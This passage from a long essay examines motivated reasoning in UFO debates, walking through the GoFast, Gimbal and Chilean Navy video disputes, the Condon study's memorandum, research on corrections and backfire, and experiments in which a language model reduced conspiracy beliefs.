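Psychologists raised the main objection to this kind of research in the 1970s. If people reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem probable, we need not assume that wanting them had any effect. Kunda calls this the most damaging criticism of the older work.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand restated this point in 2020 for political experiments. The usual design gives people with opposing politics the same evidence, or reverses the result for half of them, and attributes any difference in their judgments to political motive. But Democrats and Republicans also have different beliefs about guns, crime and the reliability of sources. Experimenters can randomly assign the evidence but not people's politics, so they can't tell whether political loyalty or these beliefs caused the difference.

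A well-known result shows how hard the two are to separate. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), gave 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results. In one version it concerned a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75 per cent of those who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who didn't, so the cream did harm. Many people see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. In another version, the same numbers showed whether crime had fallen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

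People who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream problem. On the gun-control problem, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics. Among the highly numerate, people whose side the data favoured were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people whose side it didn't. Among the less numerate, the difference was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled reasoners use their skill selectively, doing the division only when they dislike the tempting wrong answer.

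The popular claim that clever people are more biased hasn't held up well. In 2021, a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues found much weaker support for it. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The more basic finding, that people do better on numerical problems when the answer suits their politics, has stronger support.

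Even that finding might not involve a motive. The question is only what the table shows, so a person's opinion of gun laws shouldn't affect their answer. But their opinion could reasonably affect how carefully they check it, because a surprising answer gives them more reason to suspect their arithmetic.

In 2024 the economist Michael Thaler published an experimental design that addresses this problem more directly. People answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and immigration with a number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the truth was higher or lower than their number. The message was equally likely to come from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to estimate the chance that it came from the accurate one.

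By their own account, the truth had a 50 per cent chance of being higher. An honest source would therefore say "higher" half the time, and so would a dishonest one:

P("higher" if the source is honest) ÷ P("higher" if it is dishonest) = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

The message gives no evidence about whether its source is honest, whatever the person believed beforehand, so a Democrat and a Republican who gave very different numbers should both still have put the chance of honesty at 50 per cent. Instead, Thaler's sample of nearly 1,000 Americans thought messages that favoured their own party were about 9 percentage points more likely to be honest than messages that favoured the other party.

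This is the best evidence here that wanting something to be true affects judgement by itself. But it depends on people stating the number they really believe. If a man privately thinks the crime rate is higher than the cautious figure he gave, he has a good reason to trust a source that says "higher". The effect is also small compared with the gaps of 20 or 30 points in the protest experiment, so different expectations could account for much of those gaps.

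The method would suit UFO videos with a known answer. A viewer could estimate the GoFast object's speed, choosing a figure that seemed equally likely to be too high or too low. An unknown source would then tell the viewer that the object was faster than that. A believer might have said 400 mph and a sceptic 40, but they should trust the source equally if neither wanted a particular answer.

### What believers have at stake

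Tom DeLonge's To The Stars Academy published the GoFast video in March 2018, a few months after it began selling shares to the public. The company said the clip showed an unidentified aircraft flying fast and low, although the readings on the display put the object far above the sea. It had a financial interest in an exciting video, but it could also have made the same mistake as thousands of viewers who had no money involved. The description alone can't show whether the financial interest influenced it.

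Hope is probably a more common motive than money. Contact with another civilisation would be one of the most interesting events in history. Someone who has followed the subject for thirty years may also have spent much of their free time on it, and made friends and built a reputation through it. They may have put up with a lot of mockery, and a confirmed case would show that they had been right.

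The most famous study of what believers do when events prove them wrong now looks unreliable. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, is about a small group near Chicago who expected a flood in December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer. According to the book, when neither came, members who had avoided publicity began seeking converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory that people change their beliefs to escape the discomfort of holding contradictory ones.

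In a 2025 critique based on Festinger's archived papers, Thomas Kelly (not the philosopher who defended unequal scrutiny) argues that the group had sought converts before the prophecy failed, that members soon gave up their belief, and that the undercover observers influenced events. If he is right, Festinger's classic account of motivated reasoning among UFO believers was itself shaped partly by what the researchers hoped to find.

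### What sceptics have at stake

In August 1966 the University of Colorado was considering whether to run a study of UFOs for the Air Force. Robert Low, an assistant dean who became the project's coordinator, set out the arguments in a memorandum to two university administrators. One argument against the study was that the university would lose more prestige among scientists by merely admitting that UFOs might exist than it could gain from the work.

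To get round this, Low suggested having nonbelievers do almost all the research. He thought they couldn't prove a negative but would probably add an impressive body of evidence that there was nothing behind the sightings. "The trick", he wrote, was to describe the project so that the public would think it "a totally objective study", while scientists would see a group of nonbelievers doing their best to be objective, with almost no expectation of finding a saucer.

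Members of the project's staff found the memorandum in 1967 and passed it to outside critics. The physicist Edward Condon, who led the study, fired two of the staff members in February 1968, and *Look* magazine published the story that May. Low's defenders pointed out that "trick" can mean a knack rather than a deception. Low also wrote the memorandum before the project began, and Condon said he had not known about it.

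Condon's own remarks are harder to excuse. In January 1967, a few months into the work, he told an audience that he was inclined to recommend that the government stop investigating UFOs. He said he thought there was nothing in the subject, but that he wasn't supposed to reach a conclusion for another year. His final report, published in January 1969, concluded that further extensive study of UFOs probably couldn't be justified.

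The memorandum is good evidence that fear of ridicule influenced how the university planned the study. Surveys suggest the fear was reasonable and still is. In 2023 Marissa Yingling and colleagues published a survey of 1,460 academics at American research universities. Nearly a fifth said that they or someone close to them had seen a UAP, and more than a third had some interest in researching the subject. In a follow-up, more than a quarter said they might vote against giving a colleague tenure (a permanent post) for doing such research. Only about 4 per cent of those invited to the first survey replied. People who think the subject is nonsense may have been the least likely to reply, so hostility could well be more common than this.

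In 1977 the physicist Peter Sturrock surveyed 2,611 members of the American Astronomical Society about UFOs, and 1,356 replied. Just over half of them thought that UFOs certainly or probably deserved scientific study. The share was 29 per cent among those who had spent less than an hour reading about the subject and 68 per cent among those who had spent more than 365 hours. Some may have changed their minds after looking at the evidence, as believers sometimes infer from these figures, but people who already find a subject worthwhile also read more about it.

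Stigma also changes the evidence by affecting which sightings people report. A pilot who expects to be laughed at may report a sighting only when she is very sure of it, which would raise the average quality of reports. But if careful pilots keep quiet and enthusiasts don't, the average quality will fall. The number of reports doesn't show which effect is larger.

Scientific training offers partial protection at best. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* says that researchers accept results that confirm their hypothesis "more or less at face value" and look for flaws in those that don't. A more encouraging study of 253 judges and 217 lawyers, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues' *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), found that members of the public divided along cultural lines when interpreting statutes, but judges and lawyers did not. On the risks of climate change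 and marijuana, though, the judges were as polarized as everybody else.

If this holds for other professions, an infrared engineer may be fairly impartial about whether a glare comes from the camera but no better than anyone else at judging whether the Pentagon is hiding something. Likewise, a fighter pilot's training helps in judging how an aircraft handles but may not help much with video compression.

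### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Discovering that someone had a motive sometimes matters. Condon's readers had to take part of his conclusion on trust, because they couldn't reinvestigate every case. Suppose an impartial team had a 90 per cent chance of concluding that UFOs weren't worth studying if that was true, and a 30 per cent chance if it was false. Its verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 3. A team that had made up its mind beforehand might reach the same verdict 95 per cent of the time in either case, which would give a ratio of 1.

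A reader who learns from the Low memorandum that Condon's team was biased should give the team's verdict less weight, perhaps none. But the bias isn't evidence that the opposite verdict is correct, so people are mistaken when they cite the memorandum as evidence that UFOs are extraordinary.

It also has little effect on the parts of the report that readers can check. Hartmann, who analyzed the Zond IV witnesses for the same study, may have shared Low's expectations, but some of those witnesses still described windows on a burning rocket. AARO's trigonometry likewise gives the same altitude for the GoFast object whether the office hoped for a balloon or a spacecraft.

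Few people will spend a month reconstructing a camera's movements, as some have done for the Gimbal video, unless they care about the result, so ignoring everyone with a motive would leave hardly anyone to listen to. It is also hard to judge who is motivated. Kahan and colleagues note that people are quick to notice motivated reasoning in others but poor at noticing it in themselves, so an accusation of it may itself be motivated.

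A suspected motive can help readers find what a source may have left out. To The Stars Academy described the object in the GoFast video as flying low, although the range on the display implied it was higher. AARO gave the Senate a single speed for the object, without allowing for wind. Each omission made the object look more like what the organization might be expected to prefer, and anyone with the numbers can correct both.

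## How a debunking dispute unfolds: the Gimbal video

Unlike GoFast, the Gimbal video does not display the range to the object. Since 2017 people have argued about whether it shows a distant jet or a nearby craft that stopped and turned round in mid-air, and the answer depends largely on that range.

### What the video shows

An F/A-18F crew recorded the 34-second clip one evening in January 2015, about 300 miles off Jacksonville, Florida, as aircraft were returning to their carrier from a training exercise. The jet's infrared targeting pod follows a compact blob that seems to skim across a layer of cloud. The blob keeps much the same tilt for about 20 seconds, then rotates roughly 90 degrees in three short jerks and one longer sweep. The crew are surprised. They mention a "fleet" of objects on another display and say the objects are flying into a 120-knot wind (about 140 mph).

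*Reconstruction of Potential Flight Paths for the January 2015 "Gimbal" UAP* (Peings and von Rennenkampff, 2023) collects the aviators' recollections. The weapons systems officer who filmed the clip described the encounter to Senate staff. Ryan Graves, the former Navy pilot who criticised AARO's GoFast report, was in the air at the time and later saw the recordings on the ship. He says a display that plots contacts as if from above showed four to six objects making an ordinary turn, while the object in the video stopped and reversed direction without a turning circle. He puts that object 6 to 8 nautical miles from the jet, a figure he got from the officer. The Navy has released two versions of the officer's written account, both with the range blacked out.

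### A glare that turns with the camera

Mick West published a detailed explanation in March 2022. He thinks the blob is infrared glare from a heat source so bright that the camera spreads it into a shape larger than the object, hiding whatever is behind it.

A smeared phone lens shows how a glare can rotate. If you photograph a street lamp through it, a streak of light appears across the lamp. If you tilt the phone and then rotate the picture until the street is level again, the streak lies at a new angle, although the lamp hasn't moved. The targeting pod similarly rolls to follow its target, and a derotation mechanism turns the image back so that the crew see a level scene. Any glare that forms in the optics therefore rotates on the screen when the pod rolls.

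The pod has to roll most when a target passes almost straight ahead. Similarly, someone watching an aircraft pass almost overhead hardly needs to move while it is far off, but has to turn quickly as it goes over. In the video, the camera's direction moves from 54 degrees left of the jet's nose to 7 degrees right, and the long rotation comes just as it crosses the nose. To explain the jerks, West supposes that small mirrors inside the pod follow the target for the first 2 or 3 degrees, and that the heavy pod rolls only when the mirrors reach their limit.

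He relies on four observations, which The Independent's *Famous Navy UFO video is camera glare hiding something 'really interesting'* lists by name:

1. No rotation when banking. In the first 20 seconds the horizon tilts in the picture as the jet banks, but the blob doesn't tilt with it, as a solid craft should.
2. Bumps before rotation. The picture jolts slightly just before the blob turns.
3. Rotating patterns. Faint patterns of light elsewhere in the picture turn when the blob turns.
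4. Matching derotation. The blob's angle roughly follows the roll that West calculates the pod would have needed.

The bumps are the best evidence of the four. A craft several miles away can't easily shake the camera just before turning, but a motor starting up inside the camera pod could cause both the shaking and the apparent turn.

West claimed less than many people think. His summary, reproduced in Boing Boing's *"Navy UFO" moves with camera mechanisms in glaring problem for alien fans*, says the object could still be unidentified, or even an amazing craft. In his view, the glare shows only that the rotation wasn't a manoeuvre, which makes a small jet flying away from the camera a reasonable candidate. He has since stressed that the glare and the distant jet are two separate theories. In *The 'Gimbal' UFO*, a Metabunk thread from April 2026, he calls the glare very well demonstrated,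 but says of the jet only that suitable flight paths exist and that other candidates remain possible.

### The reconstruction at close range

Peings and von Rennenkampff, the former Defense Department official who thought the Yemen object was anomalous, first worked out the jet's path from its speed and bank, as AARO did for GoFast. For every tenth frame, they then drew a line from the jet in the direction the camera was pointing. The object must have been somewhere on that line at that moment.

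The camera turned 61 degrees relative to the jet, but nearly all of that compensated for the jet's own turn. The clouds moved only about nine picture widths, each 0.35 degrees across, so the camera turned about 3 degrees relative to the outside world.

The camera's lines of sight fan out about 30 nautical miles from the jet, and an aircraft could have crossed them there on a fairly straight and level path. Within 10 nautical miles they bunch together and then fold back, so an object flying into the wind there would have had to slow down and reverse. On the path that Peings and von Rennenkampff prefer, the object starts 8 nautical miles away at an airspeed of about 400 knots and slows to less than 50. It climbs about 250 feet as it turns back, in what they call a vertical U-turn. A fighter jet would need several thousand feet to make the same turn. They calculate from the blob's width that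 the object was 15 to 20 feet long, and they see no wings or exhaust plume.

This matches Graves's account well, but partly because of their assumptions. Like the aviators, they assumed that the object flew in a straight line as seen from above, so it could only have reversed without a turning circle. The reversal itself comes from the way the lines of sight fold, and is real evidence for a close object.

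They also seem to have mistaken an increase in area for an increase in width. The blob grew by about 15 per cent during the clip, so they inferred that the object ended up 13 per cent closer, and they chose a wind direction to fit. But they measured the growth by counting pixels, which gives an area. If the area grew by 15 per cent, the width grew by only about 7 per cent, and the object came about 7 per cent closer, assuming that the growth had anything to do with distance. Correcting this would change the details of the path but probably not the reversal.

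### The argument over the range

Both sides accept most of this geometry. West's simulator, Sitrec, produces the same hook at close range, and Peings and von Rennenkampff found the distant path too. But on the distant path they found, the aircraft has to speed up from 300 to 450 knots in 34 seconds, which would be odd for a jet in level flight.

In June 2023, West replied in *Peings and von Rennenkampff*, a Metabunk thread about their paper, that the two had created the acceleration by keeping the altitude exactly constant. When he kept the airspeed constant instead, the altitude hardly changed. A rough calculation supports him. Their distant aircraft is about 6,300 feet below the jet, and the camera looks down at it by only 2 degrees. They let this angle shrink by 0.05 degrees over the clip. At such a shallow angle, that change moves the point where the line of sight reaches the aircraft's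 altitude about three quarters of a nautical mile farther away. Covering the extra distance in 34 seconds takes about 80 knots. A tiny error in the angle could therefore account for much of the acceleration.

West also thinks the close path makes no physical sense, because to follow it an object would have to track the jet's movements and where its camera was pointing. In his view, preferring this path as the simpler explanation gets Occam's razor backwards.

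The recording also provides a good argument against the distant-jet explanation. A crew member identifies the object on the screen as the "L&S", which Peings and von Rennenkampff explain is the target designated on the radar. If the object was a jet 30 nautical miles away, either the radar gave a badly wrong range or the crew member was mistaken and the camera had locked on to an unrelated jet in a picture only about a third of a degree wide. Peings and von Rennenkampff also ask how a carrier group could fail to identify a jet in its own training area.

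Forum members replied that nobody has established that the radar contact and the blob were the same thing. One noticed that slides presenting the paper had added the word "radar" to two extracts from the officer's account, where the released text doesn't have it. The correction is fair, but it doesn't change what the crew member said at the time.

In March 2024 another member of *Peings and von Rennenkampff* argued that the hook is a parallax effect. If someone plots the directions to a distant, straight-flying jet at too short a range, the plotted path stops and reverses. This could explain the reversal on the aviators' display, but only if the display used a false range. Radar normally measures range directly, so the error would need a separate cause, such as a fault or electronic jamming. Graves doesn't believe the incident was part of an electronic warfare exercise.

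The size of the glare is another problem for the distant-jet explanation. At 30 nautical miles, the blob would be 55 to 75 feet wide, while an F/A-18's wingspan is about 45 feet. Peings and von Rennenkampff say that no public footage from this type of pod shows exhaust hiding a whole aircraft to this extent. West has produced rotating glares in small experiments, but a critic on Metabunk says his closest match to this rotating blob is the sun, filmed through a plastic bag with a cheap infrared camera.

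Von Rennenkampff also argues that the blob's long rotation coincides with the reversal on the close path, as if the craft were tilting to turn. West plotted the rotation against the reversal and found that they match better if the object starts 12 nautical miles away, which is outside the range the aviators gave, so the coincidence is less remarkable than it looks.

### The "new findings" of 2026

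In a video released in April 2026, von Rennenkampff claims to disprove both the glare and the distant-jet explanations "beyond any reasonable doubt" (UFOpedia, *Gimbal UAP Video Analysis Transcript*, 2026). His main new evidence is that the camera tilts gradually downwards. As a jet approaches something lower than itself, its camera has to look further down, but it wouldn't need to for another jet far ahead. After joining frames together along the clouds, he estimates the tilt at about 0.4 degrees.

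West had found a similar curve when he joined the frames, but he says nobody knows what causes it. He also points out that a definite answer would require knowing where the clouds were.

The tilt also conflicts with the 2023 paper, in which von Rennenkampff and Peings wrote that the camera's angle could not have changed by even a few tenths of a degree, because the edge of the clouds would have left the picture. The climb they reconstructed for the object depends on this. At 8 nautical miles and 2 degrees down, the object is about 1,700 feet below the jet. If it stays at that height while the distance shrinks to 6.8 nautical miles, the camera has to tilt down by about 0.35 degrees. A tilt of 0.4 degrees would therefore mean that the object stayed roughly level or sank slightly. The new finding, if correct, is evidence for a close object but against the vertical turn that was supposed to make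 it extraordinary. Von Rennenkampff also sees a slight upward tilt at the very end, which might restore some of the climb, but someone would have to redo the reconstruction to check.

His argument against the glare explanation is stronger. He stabilised the footage and found that in the first 20 seconds, when West says the pod isn't rolling, the blob doesn't turn exactly with the frame or with the clouds. West accepts that there is some rotation early in the clip that he can't explain. He calls it an outstanding issue, but a minor one compared with the bumps and the match with the calculated roll. One proposed refinement adds an extra rotation to the derotation mechanism. A critic in *The 'Gimbal' UFO* says he applied the same formula to GoFast and got a straight track across the water when it should have been curved. West has declined to check this, saying that the critic's earlier claims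 took him many hours to examine and depended on assumptions that made them meaningless.

Another critic used West's simulator to predict when the pod should roll, assuming it rolls once the mirrors are about 2 degrees off centre. Only half of the predicted rolls appear in the video. West replied that the critic had used an experimental version, and that the original fits well except at the start. The critics also point to an early bump with no rotation after it. This shows that bumps can have other causes, but it doesn't explain why they also come just before the rotations.

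Von Rennenkampff's remaining objection concerns the jerks. He knows of no footage of any targeting pod rolling in steps, and he says the pod's patent holder told him that the pod works in the opposite way to West's description. That is a serious problem for the part of the theory about mirrors, but less so for the glare explanation, since a glare could rotate unevenly for some other mechanical reason.

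### What each account needs

The table treats the glare and the distance separately because a nearby object could also produce a glare. People often combine the two, presenting the dispute as a choice between a rotating glare from a distant jet and a rotating craft nearby.

| Account | What it predicts | What it must assume | What record would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blob is a rotating glare | It turns when the pod rolls, with another step soon after the clip ends | The pod rolls in steps, and something else causes the early rotation | The pod's roll angles, or a longer copy of the video |
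| The source is a jet about 30 nautical miles away | A nearly straight, level path at a steady airspeed | The recalled range is wrong or belongs to something else, and the glare is wider than the aircraft | The radar range, or a flight record of the jet |
| The source is an object within 10 nautical miles | It slows and reverses, and the camera tilts down if the object stays level | The recalled range belongs to the blob, and the object can fly this way without visible wings | The radar range and track |

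On this evidence, the glare explanation seems quite likely to me, but only because the bumps are hard to explain otherwise. The case for the distant jet is weaker because it conflicts with what the crew said on the recording.

AARO hasn't settled the matter. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2024), AARO presented GoFast as resolved, and a senator asked it to share what it could about Gimbal as well. DVIDS, the military's media library, posted the clip the following March as *GIMBAL* (2025), without an assessment. According to IBTimes UK's *US Navy Pilots Stunned As 'Gimbal' UFO Outpaces F-18 Jets*, the case is still officially unresolved, and AARO's analysis has pointed to a sensor artefact as a possible cause of the rotation. The article doesn't name an AARO document as the source for that analysis.

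### When the usual moves are fair

Much of the argument over the Gimbal video consists of tactics that appear in almost every dispute over a UFO video, and each of them is sometimes legitimate.

When a prediction fails, its author can blame an assumption about the camera, the wind or the clouds instead of the main idea. Changing the assumption is reasonable if separate evidence supports the change or if it leads to a new, testable prediction. The extra rotation in the derotation mechanism has neither so far, because nobody has found it in a manual or in another clip. Defenders of the close path have changed their assumptions too, and one now suggests an object tilting in the wind. An aircraft flying into a 120-knot wind will start moving backwards over the ground once its airspeed drops below 120 knots, so a display of ground tracks would show a sudden reversal with no strange physics. This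 explanation is an improvement, but it makes the object much less extraordinary.

Believers often turn to the witnesses when the video alone fits an ordinary explanation. This is reasonable, because the crew saw displays that the public can't see. But a witness's memory of the object's distance is weaker evidence than a recording of it, however sure the witness is. Sceptics can also be too quick to dismiss testimony. One Metabunk member described the reported fleet of objects as purely a verbal recollection, although the crew talk about it on the video.

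The fleet also led to a dispute about the burden of proof. When West said in a debate that he didn't know what the other objects were, von Rennenkampff told him that he "has to account for it". West can argue that the blob is a glare without identifying the other objects. But if he wants to say that the source was probably a distant jet, they are relevant, because they make it more likely that the crew was following something nearby. People need evidence for what they claim. Someone who says only that the object is unidentified needs very little, but von Rennenkampff claimed to have disproved two theories, which requires a lot of evidence.

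Both sides made personal attacks in 2026. A critic told West's supporters that they were biased, and one of them asked a critic why anybody should still take him seriously. West said he would rather deal with people who use their real names. It is reasonable to use people's records to decide whose long analysis to read first, but an anonymous critic's test of GoFast is as easy to repeat as anyone else's.

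The most common mistake may be to treat a partial explanation as a complete one. The headline of PetaPixel's *Famous Navy UFO Video Was Actually Camera Glare, Evidence Suggests* (2022) could easily leave readers thinking West had identified the object. In *The 'Gimbal' UFO*, a forum member wrote that once the rotation is explained, the video shows only a distant source with glare. But explaining the rotation doesn't show that the source was distant. Von Rennenkampff makes the reverse mistake when he treats the unexplained first 20 seconds as a refutation of the whole glare theory. A partial explanation can still matter a great deal. Many people thought the object extraordinary because it rotated, and if the camera caused the rotation, their belief should rest only on whatever other reasons they had.

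### The Chilean Navy video

On 11 November 2014 a Chilean Navy helicopter was flying north along the coast west of Santiago, at about 4,500 feet, when a technician testing its infrared camera noticed a strange object. On the screen it looked like two blobs stuck together. He filmed it for just over nine minutes, during which it twice released a long plume. The crew thought it was 35 to 40 miles away, at about their own height and speed. Two radar stations found nothing there, and nobody answered the crew's radio calls.

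CEFAA, the Chilean government's UFO office, studied the video for two years and held at least eight meetings about it. French analysts suggested that it showed an airliner dumping waste water as it came in to land. The Chileans replied that radar would have detected the airliner, and that an airliner needs permission to dump anything. These were good objections to that particular airliner, but CEFAA took them as ruling out all aircraft. On 5 January 2017 the writer Leslie Kean announced in HuffPost that most of the committee had agreed to call the object a UAP.

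Members of Metabunk checked public flight-tracking data within days. According to West in *Explained*, their first answer, flight LA330, was wrong. It looked right on a map, but it hadn't taken off when the crew first saw the object, and the match worked only if the camera's clock was off by about a minute. They then proposed that the crew had filmed two airliners in succession. Only a three-dimensional reconstruction showed that a single airliner, Iberia flight IB6830, fitted the whole video.

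The airliner was about 35 miles away when the crew first saw it, as they had guessed. But it was climbing well above them, and less than five minutes later it was 65 miles away. The radar operators had been looking for something low and near. The blobs were heat from the airliner's two pairs of engines, and they tilted when it banked. The plumes were condensation trails.

Robert Powell, a UFO investigator, found an apparent flaw in this. The camera's display showed it pointing about 9 degrees to the right of the helicopter's nose, but radar data put the airliner 18 degrees to the right. Kean reported in a second article in HuffPost that Rob Jeffs, a British programmer, had then used a landmark on the coast to work out where the camera was really pointing. He found that its reading was about 7 degrees out. The helicopter's course was 17.4 degrees, so with a camera reading of about 10 degrees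 the corrected bearing is

17.4 + 10 + 7 = 34.4 degrees

and the airliner's was 34.3. Jeffs had rescued the explanation by changing an assumption about the camera, as West's supporters tried to do for Gimbal. But he measured the error from the coastline, without using the position of the airliner, so he couldn't have chosen it to make the answer come out right.

In September 2024 the explanation passed another test. After questions from von Rennenkampff and another critic, West put LA330's track into his simulator to see where the second airliner should appear in the video. He reports in *Explained* that he found it there.

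Dunning (2022), in *The Chilean Navy UFO*, blames CEFAA's failure on its members, who he thinks were almost certainly UFO enthusiasts first and civil servants second. He may be right, but the flight track would have refuted their conclusion even if they had been lifelong sceptics. Some people still reject that evidence. When The Black Vault published the official Chilean file in 2023, the YouTuber who had obtained it considered the case open. Anyone who holds that view now has to believe that an unknown craft stayed between the helicopter and the airliner for nine minutes and copied its turns.

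The flight track could end the argument because the people who recorded it didn't know about the video and so had no reason to favour either side. It also supplied the range, which the camera couldn't measure, and showed where the airliner was at each moment. West and his colleagues had to drop LA330 because they couldn't adjust its track to fit their explanation.

Gimbal has no record like this. The jet West proposes has no flight number. The date is in doubt, as it is for GoFast, although the video file's metadata supports 24 January over the official 21 January. Peings and von Rennenkampff have asked the department to release the radar data or, if that is too secret, just the approximate range. On the geometry both sides accept, a range of 8 nautical miles would rule out West's distant jet, and a range of 30 would rule out the vertical turn.

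## Whether debunkings change minds

The YouTuber still considered the Chilean case open years after Metabunk's members had matched it to a flight track. Sceptics remember believers like him, but he may not be typical of the people who saw the explanation. To find out what corrections usually do, researchers show a correction to a randomly chosen group and compare their beliefs afterwards with those of people who didn't see it.

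### The backfire effect

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave students mock news articles containing a misleading claim by a politician, and added a correction to some copies. One article implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion of 2003. Among conservatives, 32 per cent of those who read it without the correction agreed that Iraq had had them, compared with 64 per cent of those who also read the correction. This result became known as the backfire effect, and many people took it to mean that facts cannot change a committed believer's mind.

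The evidence for such a broad conclusion was weak. Nyhan and Reifler found the effect in only two of their five tests, and the weapons experiment had just 130 students, not all of them conservative. A repeat of that experiment the next year did not reproduce the effect.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. The version published in a journal in 2019 covered five experiments with more than 10,100 people. It tested corrections on 52 issues, chosen because they were divisive and backfire seemed most likely. Typically, people read a misleading claim by a politician from either party, and a random half also read a correction based on neutral data. None of the 52 corrections reliably backfired. An early draft had reported one exception, again on Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when the question was simpler.

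The original question was unusual in asking students whether they agreed that Iraq had had the weapons but Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them before US forces arrived. A student who was already sure the weapons existed could take the failure to find them as a sign that Saddam had hidden them. Backfire may therefore be more likely when a belief includes a claim about concealment, as many beliefs about UFOs do.

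### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

People can accept a correction and still reason as if they had never heard it. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a cupboard. A later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, but when Johnson and Seifert asked why the fire had produced so much smoke, many still mentioned the paint. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect.

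After the correction, readers relied less on the paint as an explanation when the reports also mentioned evidence of arson. A reader who learns only that the cupboard was empty has no other cause for the fire, and paint would still explain the smoke very well. Arson gives the reader another cause to reason from.

Debunkings of UFO videos differ in the same way. "Iberia flight IB6830" explains the two blobs, the plumes and the tilt in the Chilean video, so a viewer who accepts it no longer needs an unknown craft to explain them. AARO found that the GoFast object did not move anomalously, but this finding does not identify the object. A viewer may accept the trigonometry and still think of GoFast a month later as the video of the fast craft.

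The order of a debunking matters less than people used to think. *Misinformation and Fact-checking*, a review of earlier research, advised against repeating false claims. But in the experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, the format made no difference immediately afterwards, and after a delay it worked better to state the myth first and then correct it. In the same experiments, people who saw only myths being corrected, with no facts affirmed, became less likely to believe true statements on the subject. The Navy videos are authentic, but a channel that posts only exposed UFO cases could similarly leave viewers doubting that they are.

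A replacement explanation has the same psychological advantage whether or not it is true. An analyst who says "balloon" because audiences dislike "we don't know" may well persuade people, but is still guessing.

### The U-2 and official denials

The US Air Force once knowingly gave the public false explanations for UFO sightings. The U-2, a secret spy plane, first flew in August 1955, and its silver body could reflect sunlight at altitudes where nobody expected an aircraft. Investigators at Project Blue Book, the Air Force's public UFO inquiry, checked reports against the U-2's flight records. When they found a match, they couldn't say so, and according to the Deseret News they blamed natural phenomena such as ice crystals and temperature inversions.

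The story comes from *A Die-hard Issue* (Haines, 1997), a history of the CIA's interest in UFOs that draws on the agency's own files. The Independent reported that Haines thought the deception was perhaps justified, but that it "added fuel to the later conspiracy theories".

He also repeated an estimate by CIA officials that secret reconnaissance flights accounted for more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. This is much harder to believe. Blue Book received about 316 reports in the six months before the U-2's first flight and about 326 in the six months after. The programme was still small then, so these figures don't rule out a larger effect later, but they show no sign of a new source as large as all the others combined. Most sightings were also at night, when an unlit aircraft at 60,000 feet would have been invisible. Sceptics who quote the estimate to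 explain those reports are relying on an official claim they would probably question if it favoured the other side.

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *UFO Expert Mark Rodeghier Questions Air Force Secrecy* (2026) was still discussing the deception, alongside a UFO researcher's doubts about the Air Force's investigations. The deception is a fair reason to give official explanations less weight, and for someone who already distrusts the source, a denial can even count as evidence of a cover-up. But the Air Force was hiding an American aircraft, so when an official explanation looks wrong, the precedent raises the probability that the object was American much more than the probability that it was alien.

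### Arguing with a language model

Psychologists have often assumed that people keep believing conspiracy theories despite contrary evidence because the beliefs meet a need, such as for certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether most counterarguments instead fail because they don't address a believer's own reasons. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then rate their belief from 0 to 100. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model instructed to change their minds. A comparison group chatted with it about something unrelated.

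The conversations took about eight minutes. They reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chats did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers followed up with the first group after 10 days and after two months, belief had not significantly recovered. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

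In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues. The researchers had told the journal that they had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Retraction Watch reported that the researchers say their findings survive a reanalysis. The corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the summary still gives a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasts two months.

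Newer experiments make the basic result more secure and help explain it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| | People | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
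| People told it was a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| People told the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 203 | 1.4 |

The effect clearly weakened only when the facts and arguments were removed. Without them, the AI relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, which achieved little. A single message was about 79 per cent as effective as a conversation, after allowing for the small fall in the comparison group. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so a friendly tone or a neutral framing may still contribute something.

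People don't seem to have changed their minds just because they defer to machines. Those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but those with low trust still shifted by about 11 points. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a separate experiment in which the effect did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a person or an AI. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that the method also reduced beliefs closely tied to prejudice.

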